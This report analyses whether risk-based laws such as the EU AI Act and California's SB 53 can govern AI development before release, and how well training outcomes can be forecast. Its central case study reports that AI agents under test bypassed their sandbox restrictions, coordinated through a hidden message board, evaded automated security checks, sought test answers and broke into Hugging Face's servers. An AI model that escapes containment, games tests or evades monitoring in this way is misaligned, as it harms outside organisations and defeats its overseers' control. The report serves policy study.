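# Can a risk-based approach be applied to AI development when its outcomes are hard to predict?

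## What is a risk-based approach, and what would it mean to apply one to AI development?

Risk-based regulation sets and enforces rules whose strictness depends on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a fairground ride gets more inspections than a park bench. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have worked this way for decades, and the European Union built its AI Act around the same idea. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the European Commission calls it the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI.

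AI development means everything a company does with a model before release: designing it, training it in one or more stages, testing it and using it in-house. A risk-based approach would mean setting how careful a developer must be according to an estimate of how much harm this work could do. That estimate is difficult to make because developers often cannot predict what a model will be able to do or how it will fail.

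### Likelihood times severity

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). In practice, "combined" usually means multiplied. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) uses the example of a volcano, without figures. Suppose the volcano has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a huge eruption that would kill 2,000 people, and a 1 in 50 chance of a moderate one that would kill 25. The expected deaths per year are 0.2 from the huge eruption and 0.5 from the moderate one. The moderate eruption is therefore the greater risk, and a town that can take only one precaution should prepare for that. This calculation is impossible without a list of possible eruptions and both a probability and a death toll for each.

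Mature industries express limits on risk as probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation rule that a failure which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In Britain, a risk of death from a nuclear plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of operation and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

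People use "risk-based" to mean two different things. In the first sense, a regulator targets the riskiest activities and lightens the load on everyone else, as when a food inspector visits sushi bars every month and bakeries once a year. Schuett (2023) uses the term this way in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*. In the second sense, the law makes a business manage its own risks, so a sushi bar would have to work out where its fish might spoil and act on what it finds. The first approach requires only a rough idea of which kinds of business are riskier, while the second requires detailed knowledge of a particular business.

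Under the AI Act, legislators ranked uses of AI by risk in advance, and Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to run their own risk management. Ebers (2024) observes in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that because legislators have already done the ranking, these providers mostly have to reduce risks rather than assess them. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, however, must evaluate their models and assess the large-scale risks themselves.

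### Five stages, and what each needs to know

Firms assess and reduce risk through a fairly standard routine, which Ziosi and colleagues take from the international standard ISO 31000 and divide into five stages.

1. Planning. The firm states what the system is for, who will use it and where its boundaries lie, and decides how much risk it will accept. It needs to know the purpose and the setting.
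2. Identification. Staff list the sources of harm, the events these could lead to, the existing controls and the consequences. They need to know how the system ought to behave. One classic technique, the hazard and operability study, goes through a process with prompts such as "no", "more" and "less" and looks for departures from the design intent.
3. Analysis. The firm estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It needs records of past failures, or a working system to test.
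4. Evaluation. The firm compares those estimates with the limits it set in planning and decides whether to go ahead. It needs estimates and limits in the same units.
5. Mitigation. The firm reduces the risk until it is acceptable. It needs to know which safeguards work and how often they fail.

A gap at one stage of a risk assessment leaves a gap at the next. If nobody knows what a system is for, it is unclear where the list of hazards should end, and nobody can estimate the likelihood of a hazard that is not on the list.

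Developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, mostly define their limits by capability rather than risk. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Ziosi and colleagues reasonably object that ability is only a proxy for risk. A threshold captures the possibility of harm but tends to leave out the circumstances that make harm likely, such as who is trying to cause it. Thresholds are still attractive because a company can set one without knowing whether its next model will cross it.

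### Sorting by use

The AI Act has four tiers. The first bans certain practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight bans have applied since February 2025, and a ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual imagery, takes effect in December 2026. The second tier covers high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants' CVs, scoring exams or assisting in robotic surgery. Systems for these uses will have to meet strict requirements before they are sold. The third tier requires disclosure, so that a chatbot's users know they are talking to a machine. The fourth covers everything else, from spam filters to video games, and imposes no such duties.

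A system's tier depends mainly on its intended use and very little on its code. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system as high-risk if it is a product that already needs outside safety checks, or a safety component of one, or if its use appears on a list in the Act. A program that grades university students is high-risk, while one that does the same in a casual language-learning app is not, according to a law firm's summary in WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

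This works well for a CV sorter, which has one purpose, but badly for a model that can draft a contract, debug software and explain a blood test. It works even worse while the model is still in training.

### How a company makes a model

Development begins with design, when a team chooses the neural network's structure and size, the training data and the amount of computing power. At this point the network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with random values.

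The main training run, or pre-training, comes next. Software feeds the network text, has it repeatedly predict the next fragment, and adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink each error. A run for a frontier model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, and engineers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. The model picks up whatever helps it predict text, including text that contains chemistry or French, without anyone programming in that knowledge.

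The resulting model is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. The company therefore trains it further (fine-tuning) on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. This stage produces the model's polite tone, most of its refusals and much of its skill at long tasks. Meanwhile, staff and outside experts measure what the model can do and try to make it misbehave. Employees may also use the model inside the company, including to build its successor. This internal use can start well before release, and can happen even if the model is never released.

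Developers can release a model on a website, through a paid connection for other companies' software, or as a file that anyone can download. The model can still change after release, because others may modify or fine-tune it into a new one, according to the Act's preamble (*Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, ai-act-law.eu).

The Act defines intended use by what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, but a company halfway through pre-training has written little of this. Waiting for these documents would not fully solve the problem, because, as Zanotti and colleagues point out, people can adapt a general-purpose model to purposes that nobody need have anticipated in training. Their example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning an existing model for conversation, and which had a million users in five days.

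Under the draft guidelines, if the provider of a finished product does not clearly rule out high-risk uses, regulators may treat the system as intended for them, and a blanket disclaimer is not enough to prevent this, according to WSGR Data Advisor. If the same rule were applied during training, every general-purpose model would be high-risk by default, however weak or capable, and the classification would no longer rank models by risk.

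Legislators anticipated some of this and gave general-purpose models separate rules, which exempt models still in research and development before release. For the most powerful models, the concern is "systemic" risk, which grows with a model's capabilities and reach, according to the European Commission's *Recital 110* page.

### What else could a rule aim at?

Schuett explains that a rule can pick out AI systems by how developers make them, what people use them for, or what they can do. He checks each approach against the qualities a legal definition should have, such as precision, flexibility and excluding harmless cases.

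| A rule could aim at | In its favour | Against it | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the system is made | Precise, and easy to check | Catches harmless systems, such as game-playing programs; may date quickly | Yes, the developer chooses it |
| What it is used for | Precise, and close to the actual harm | New uses keep appearing | Not for a general-purpose model |
| What it can do | Survives changes in technique | Catches harmless systems: a vending machine moves physical objects, as an industrial robot does | Only as a forecast |

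The last column is not Schuett's. He recommends combining targets, for example in a rule that covers police use of facial recognition systems trained with a particular method. He expected that for much more general systems, uses would be a less fruitful target and attention would shift towards capabilities. He also rated capabilities as practicable, partly because the law already has workable definitions of some of them. That rating holds for a finished system that can be tested, but nobody can observe a model's capabilities before it is trained, even though they are the target that suits general models best.

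The developer does know on the first day how it will make the model, and the AI Act uses this information. If training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), the law presumes that the model belongs in the systemic-risk class.

Ebers thinks this is a mistake, and his criticism carries some weight because he is a friend of the approach. Risk-based regulation, he argues, makes governments set priorities, sends scarce inspectors where the danger is greatest and can balance a technology's benefits against its harms. His complaint is that the Act often does something else. It has no proper weighing of benefits. Its list of high-risk uses rests on thin evidence; the Commission itself admitted that solid data on harms from AI were scarce, and relied heavily on public consultations. The list is also closed, so that a tool for spotting duplicate records can land in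 the high-risk tier and leave its maker to argue its way out. As for the computing threshold, he says that smaller models can be just as risky, and that France and Germany lobbied to keep two European start-ups below the line. (A technology industry association, CCIA Europe, supported the research. Ebers states that the views are his own.)

Much of this is persuasive, and computing power is a crude proxy for danger. But Ebers also holds that a true risk-based approach regulates only applications, not the technology itself, and he concludes that the duties on systemic-risk models are not really risk-based. If that is right, a risk-based rule for developing general-purpose models is impossible by definition, since there is no application yet during development. This seems hasty, because regulators can assess the likelihood and severity of harm from an activity as well as from a product's use.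 For example, they set the rules for an explosives factory by what could explode on the premises, whatever the customer wants the explosives for.

Ebers also concedes that nobody can reliably assess a new technology like AI in advance. His answer is that regulators and firms must monitor systems throughout their life cycle and correct the rules when they turn out to be wrong. This is sensible for harms that appear after release and early enough to act on, but it helps less with harms that arise during development.

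### Three ways of not knowing

How far anyone can get with the five stages depends on what kind of thing they don't know. Risk, in the narrow sense, means knowing the possible outcomes and their probabilities well enough to calculate with them. Roulette fits this definition exactly, and car insurance for a million customers comes close.

Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, you can list the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for assigning them probabilities. For example, a new boss at work may keep your team, merge it with another or close it, and any percentage you put on these outcomes is a guess.

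Deep ambiguity means that people cannot even list all the possible outcomes. A family buying its first smartphone in 2008 could have foreseen a cracked screen or a very large bill, but not the effects of apps that did not exist yet.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that frontier AI involves deep ambiguity, because analysts cannot list everything that might go wrong. They contrast this with medicine. A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does, so the main remaining task is to find out how often a given dose causes it.

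Developers may still be able to begin a risk assessment that they cannot complete. A single training run can involve all three conditions. Engineers have good figures for how often chips fail during a run. The finished model might help a novice build a biological weapon, but nobody can give a well-founded probability for that outcome. There may also be abilities and failures that no one has thought to look for, and it is disputed whether risk assessment can still work when these exist.

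Asking whether AI development is "too unpredictable" for a risk-based approach is too broad, because planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation each need different knowledge. A developer gains that knowledge at different points between the first design meeting and release. The question to settle is which of these five stages a developer or a regulator can carry out before anyone knows what the model can do.

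## Do current risk-based laws cover AI development, or only release and use?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing in-house broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking a very hard test of hacking skill and were looking for the answers. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the break-in.

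The problems began two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In May and June, the company was training several research models with reinforcement learning. It gave many of the models' running copies, called agents, no internet access and no way to contact each other. The agents got around both restrictions, and an internal team noticed in late May. A security monitor raised another alarm on 27 June. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that staff traced the alarm to an improvised message board the agents were using, and decided that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents caused so much activity that an internal service went down. Security staff closed some gaps, rebuilt the service and let testing resume. The managers handling the outage did not know about the message board.

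The agents were online again by 8 July and had broken into Hugging Face by 11 July. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring detected the agents on 19 July, and the company disclosed its part on 21 July.

Other AI developers have had incidents like OpenAI's. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) and other sources report that an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests, and that a Google model did the same to three companies. Meta has disclosed a similar case. So development can harm outsiders before a model is released. For each law, the question is therefore whether it applied to OpenAI's research model in June, when there was still time to stop the tests.

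### The EU's two exclusions

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model or system before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Placing on the market means making a model or system available in the EU for the first time. Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use, including the supplier's own use. Article 2(6) also excludes models and systems that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.

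Both exclusions are normal for a law about products. An unfinished toaster won't start a fire in a customer's kitchen, so a law about toasters can wait until they go on sale. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the AI Act is "product legislation" of this kind, which is why it fits incidents involving unreleased models poorly. In the Hugging Face incident, a model caused harm outside the company developing it before it had been released.

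As an exception to Article 2(8), the Act covers testing in real-world conditions. This exception seems aimed at planned trials, such as a hospital trying a diagnostic tool on real patients. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear whether the exception also covers a test that its designers meant to keep in a sealed environment.

Legislators amended the Act in 2026, mainly to give companies more time. Rules for certain high-risk systems now start in December 2027, and rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products start in August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The amendments did not settle the argument about testing. In September, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Act will need updating if the exemption is as broad as some lawyers think.

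### Duties that reach back to the start of training

However, some of the Act's duties seem to cover development. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce risk applies to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement."

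The Code of Practice is more specific. Companies can sign it voluntarily to help show compliance, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that signatories must assess systemic risk throughout the model's life, and may continue *development* only if they judge the risk acceptable. They must identify, analyze, evaluate and mitigate that risk while the model is still in training. These requirements are about as close as current law comes to a risk-based rule for AI development.

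Pistillo explains how the Act can exclude development and also regulate it from the first day by separating two questions, whether the Act covers a given model and how far back the duties go once it does. On this reading, a company that is going to sell a model has duties reaching back to pre-training, but it has none for a model that never comes within the Act's scope.

This makes some sense as law, but less as a way of managing risk. Two models can be the same size, train on the same chips and pose the same danger to outsiders, yet only the one going on sale may fall under Article 55. OpenAI describes its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in its commercial line that also played a smaller role in the break-in. The company may not have decided whether to release a model when training starts, so a business decision made months later could determine whether a risk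 assessment in the third week of training was compulsory.

Frontier training is expensive, and companies probably do most large runs to make something they can sell, which a defender of the Act could point out. But OpenAI says it was training several research models in May and June that it had no plan to release. Models that do reach the public can also spend a long time inside the company first. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available within OpenAI for six months before its release, and cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

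### Models used only in-house

Much therefore depends on whether internal use counts as putting a model on the market. Lawyers disagree because of a distinction between models and systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it do something.

The case that the Act covers internal use is quite strong for systems. The Act applies to anyone who puts a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union." An American developer that gives its Dublin staff an in-house coding assistant has arguably done this. The Act also applies to people in the EU who use a system under their own authority, and to foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a company that runs an AI researcher abroad and sends the results to its European employees.

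For models, the Act mentions only placing on the market, and the ordinary meaning of those words supports the opponents, because a model on its maker's own servers is not on a market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Its preamble adds that the duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, from the law firm Weil, therefore answers "Generally, no" to whether the Act applies to internal use, with those two exceptions.

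One of two replies Pistillo considers is to read "market" broadly enough to cover any use of a model in the course of business, including the developer's own use. He admits that this would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service, which is a good reason to doubt this reading.

He finds the other reply more persuasive. According to the preamble, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model also counts as being on the market. A model needs tools, computing power and access to files to write code or run experiments, and once it has those it is part of a system. On this reading, most worrying internal uses bring the model under the Act.

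The Commission leans towards treating internal use as covered, but has not committed itself. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission's guidelines include, among their examples of placing a model on the market, use in internal processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect people's rights. The Commission told MLex that internal use "might" count and that it would look at each incident separately. Lagodinsky replied that this was not enough for legal certainty. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

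The Act probably applies to a model that a developer's engineers use every day to write the code for its next product, at least if some of those engineers are in the EU, because that use seems essential to providing a product. It is much harder to say whether the Act applies in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI was still testing the research model, and Pistillo concludes that research, testing and development before internal use begins arguably fall outside the Act. Article 2(6) might also exempt the model if OpenAI had built it and put it into service purely for scientific research.

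The Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, because a model that helps build its successors could speed up development beyond what people can supervise. Yet a model built only for AI research is more likely to qualify for the scientific exemption than one that also does other work, such as answering customers' emails. A court may have to decide whether commercial work on the next model counts as "scientific" research under the Act.

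### When the model gets out

The Commission also has an argument that does not depend on internal use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting, quotes an unnamed official as saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase". The official said the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates around the world, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the event to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

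Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, calls this "a bit of a stretch". He thinks the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the exemption cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an agent is operating in the real world.

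Uuk is right that it would be strange if a company could do damage across Europe and defend itself by saying it was only testing. But even if the Commission wins this argument, a duty to manage risk that starts on the day of the escape comes too late to prevent it. The company would mostly have to report the escape and clean up. By contrast, laboratories that handle dangerous viruses have to follow rules while the viruses are still in storage.

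The reporting duty is also disputed. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, and the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Code of Practice allows five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents might not be. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* questions whether the break-in was reportable, because the duty applies only once a company has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI never did so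 with the model mainly responsible.

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, about the Hugging Face incident. It did not report an earlier incident in May, when models under test reached RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares says the Commission considers that OpenAI was required to report it.

The AI Office could not have enforced anything in June anyway, because its powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. It sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*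 (2026) reported. Among other things, the AI Office wants to know whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

The AI Office's remedies still come from product law. Soares reports that the office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Scannell disputes that it can keep a model off the European market, and thinks fines are the most it can impose. Their disagreement about recalls hardly matters for a model that was never on sale, because such a model can't be recalled.

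### California's "foreseeable and material" risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers development much more directly. A company becomes a "frontier developer" under the law when it starts training a large enough model, whether or not it plans to sell it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute materially to a disaster. The definition does not require a customer to be involved.

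The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. It must also come about through the model giving expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The Hugging Face break-in fits two of these descriptions but was far below the required scale.

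The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of internal-use risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This duty applies even before a model is released, so it could cover models like OpenAI's research model.

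The definition covers only "foreseeable" risks, so it leaves out outcomes that nobody has foreseen, and under deep ambiguity some of those matter. The risk must also be "material", but under Knightian uncertainty it is hard to say whether even a foreseen risk is large enough to qualify. The company makes that judgement first, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

This wording is defensible because it is unreasonable to punish people for failing to assess something that nobody could have thought of. Courts usually take "foreseeable" to mean what a sensible person in the field would have foreseen, whatever the defendant actually foresaw, so the law covers more risks as the field gains experience. After the summer of 2026, no frontier developer can plausibly claim that an agent breaking out of a test is unforeseeable. The drawback is that the definition excludes the first incident of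 each kind, which with this technology could be serious.

The break-in at an outside company could plausibly have been foreseen in June. By then one OpenAI team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission, and on-call staff had looked into the agents' message board. But a quarterly summary at the end of June would have mentioned this only if the people who saw the agents had told the summary's writers and somebody had treated it as a matter of *catastrophic* risk. The managers dealing with the outage a week later had not heard about the message board.

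Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, raise another worry about such duties. If a company has to report only the assessments it makes, and the law sets no minimum standard for them, the easiest way to comply is to assess less. California requires summaries of "any" assessment, so the state receives summaries only of the assessments the company chose to make.

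### What counts as an incident

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. Arnold and Llerena point out that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so any gap in the definition affects all three laws.

Three of the four types of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in the definition of catastrophic risk. The fourth type covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Such deception is reportable only if it happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

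In July, when few details were public, Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in arguably did not qualify. The test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not deception, so the condition about the test's purpose was arguably met. They were unsure whether there had been deception, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide. They thought increased catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, since the financial losses were limited and nobody was hurt.

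According to The Next Web, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, though they made less effort to avoid humans. This strengthens the case for deception. OpenAI has also called the incident a "warning shot" about what highly capable agents can do, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that it showed no increase in catastrophic risk.

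But all of this came out weeks later, because OpenAI chose to investigate and publish. Arnold and Llerena's best point is that the laws have the order of events backwards. A report is supposed to prompt an investigation, but without an investigation nobody can tell whether a model was deceptive or what its behaviour implies about the risk of catastrophe. The reports need to contain little more than a date and a short summary. Some of the state laws also restrict what agencies may pass on about companies' internal use, so a finding that mattered to national security could stay with a state agency in Illinois.

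Their remedy is for states to collect more information about unreleased models and about surprising events, even when no harm has followed. That would suit a technology whose failures are hard to foresee, since people can report an event without having predicted it.

### Counting arithmetic

These duties apply only to models trained with enough computation. California's threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's amended law uses the same computing threshold as California's.

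These thresholds are well suited to a law about development because a company can estimate before training starts whether a model will cross them. The AI Act relies on this by requiring providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be well before training ends.

The case against training-compute thresholds has grown stronger as methods have changed. When models improved mainly through larger pre-training runs, more computation usually meant more ability, so the total was a decent rough guide to danger. Developers now also get better results from reinforcement learning, from letting a finished model reason for longer about each problem, and from having many copies work together. California's total includes reinforcement learning and other later training, but no training total measures how much computing power a model uses once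 it is running, or how many copies are working together.

OpenAI's investigation suggests that this matters. Agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning effort drove most of the incident. They pooled their discoveries across tests that were supposed to be separate, which made them far more capable together than any one of them alone. Earlier training had also sometimes rewarded cheating. Nobody could have learned any of this from the number of operations in the training run alone.

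Still, the thresholds did not fail in this case. OpenAI is the sort of developer legislators had in mind, and any sensible threshold would have included it. Thresholds are more likely to fail for smaller firms that use less computing power. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If some come from such firms, they could be about as dangerous as the research model was in July but fall below California's computing threshold, or below its revenue threshold and so outside the heavier duties. Lowering the thresholds would cover more of these models, but also many harmless ones, and regulators would have to recalculate the thresholds each time training became more efficient.

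### Federal powers

American investigators are acting without waiting for new AI laws. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. A non-profit is suing OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI says the case is completely without merit. These actions don't require proof that a model was on the market, but they all require something to have gone wrong first.

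The White House has focused on the period just before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which companies would let the government examine their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

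The government used export controls to take two leading models out of use for more than two weeks, without a new statute. But it is hard to call this a risk-based approach when outsiders cannot see how officials estimate the risk. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

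OpenAI's agents first got around their restrictions in May, during training. A government examination 30 days before release also comes too late to catch such behavior when it first occurs, and if the company never plans to release the model, there is no release date to schedule the examination by.

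## How far can developers predict what a training run will produce?

A rule that applies during training relies on some forecast of the finished model. The forecast may be of the model's prediction error (how badly it guesses the next fragment of text), its scores on benchmarks (standard tests), or whether it will have a dangerous ability such as skill at hacking. It may also be of how the model will behave, for example whether it will deceive people or exceed its permissions, or of what will happen in the world once people use it. Researchers can sometimes forecast prediction error to within 1%, but they have hardly any way to forecast behaviour.

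### Prediction error

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate prediction error using the sentence "I really like chocolate". Software gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability the model assigned to "chocolate". It repeats this for every fragment, or token, in a body of text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. Researchers call this average the loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower loss is better. A model that gave the right token a probability of 10% every time would have a loss of 2.3, and at 50% its loss would be 0.69.

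A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to the size of the model, the amount of training data and the computing power. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A and B set how much loss comes from limited model size and limited data, and the exponents α and β set how fast those two losses shrink as N and D grow. A training run takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the formula needs no separate symbol for computing power.

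Hoffmann and colleagues fitted values of 1.69 for E, 406.4 for A, 410.7 for B, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data would take a hundred times the computing power and lower the loss to about 1.81.

To forecast a large model's loss before training it, a developer trains many small models and fits a scaling law to their losses. *Predict before you train* (2026) tests this method on models of particle physics data. The study fitted a law to 136 combinations of model size and computing budget, then trained five more models with up to 113 times as much computation as the largest run in the fit. All five losses came within 1% of the forecast, and the average error was 0.26%. Forecasts for language models can extrapolate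 even further. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes predicting that model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

These forecasts assume that the developer trains the large model in the same way as the small ones. Better data or a better network design changes the constants used in the forecasts. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of each year's public datasets and design recipes from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and improvements in design by a factor of 3.7. Developers can also miss an improvement if they test it only in small runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new techniques do little for small models,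 or even harm them, but help increasingly as training runs grow.

### A break in the trend

A developer that can forecast its next run may still be unable to predict its models' loss in two years, because by then it will be training them differently. OpenAI's record is a good example. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed loss as a measure that developers could share for safety purposes.

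In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed pretraining losses for METR, using data from 13 models measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. The trend changed in February 2026, and loss then fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

The exact multiple depends on how one draws the lines. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports METR's range as four to ten times in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

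*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a pseudonymous forum user, offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pre-training, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the old trend was unusually flat, and the new one is steeper partly because OpenAI is catching up. This is plausible, and it would make the new rate a poor guide to 2027. It is weaker evidence that outsiders could have forecast the break, because the hints are much easier to piece together after seeing the graph.

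### Benchmark scores

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, which is not what most people want to know. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss does not capture what a model learns later through reinforcement learning.

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss can mislead developers about its capabilities, either by missing a gain or by suggesting one that doesn't appear. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were about the same, but they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Techkoll reports that when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in 2026, two indexes that combine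 many benchmarks showed no matching change in trend. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which loss does not measure.

Researchers try to forecast test scores directly, with decent results for ordinary tests. Some scores rise steadily as models grow, others level off and a few get worse, so no single curve fits them all. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a small neural network that learns these patterns from the training histories of public models. On 66 tasks, its accuracy forecasts were off by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve.

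Averages like these don't show that some tests are harder to predict than others. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives each forecast a range meant to contain the true score 95% of the time. Most of the ranges are narrow, but they are wider for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories. Most of the spread on these two tests comes from real differences between models rather than imprecise fitting. The uncertainty on GPQA is a problem for predicting weapons risks, because graduate-level science is closer to the abilities needed to develop weapons than what most school-level tests measure.

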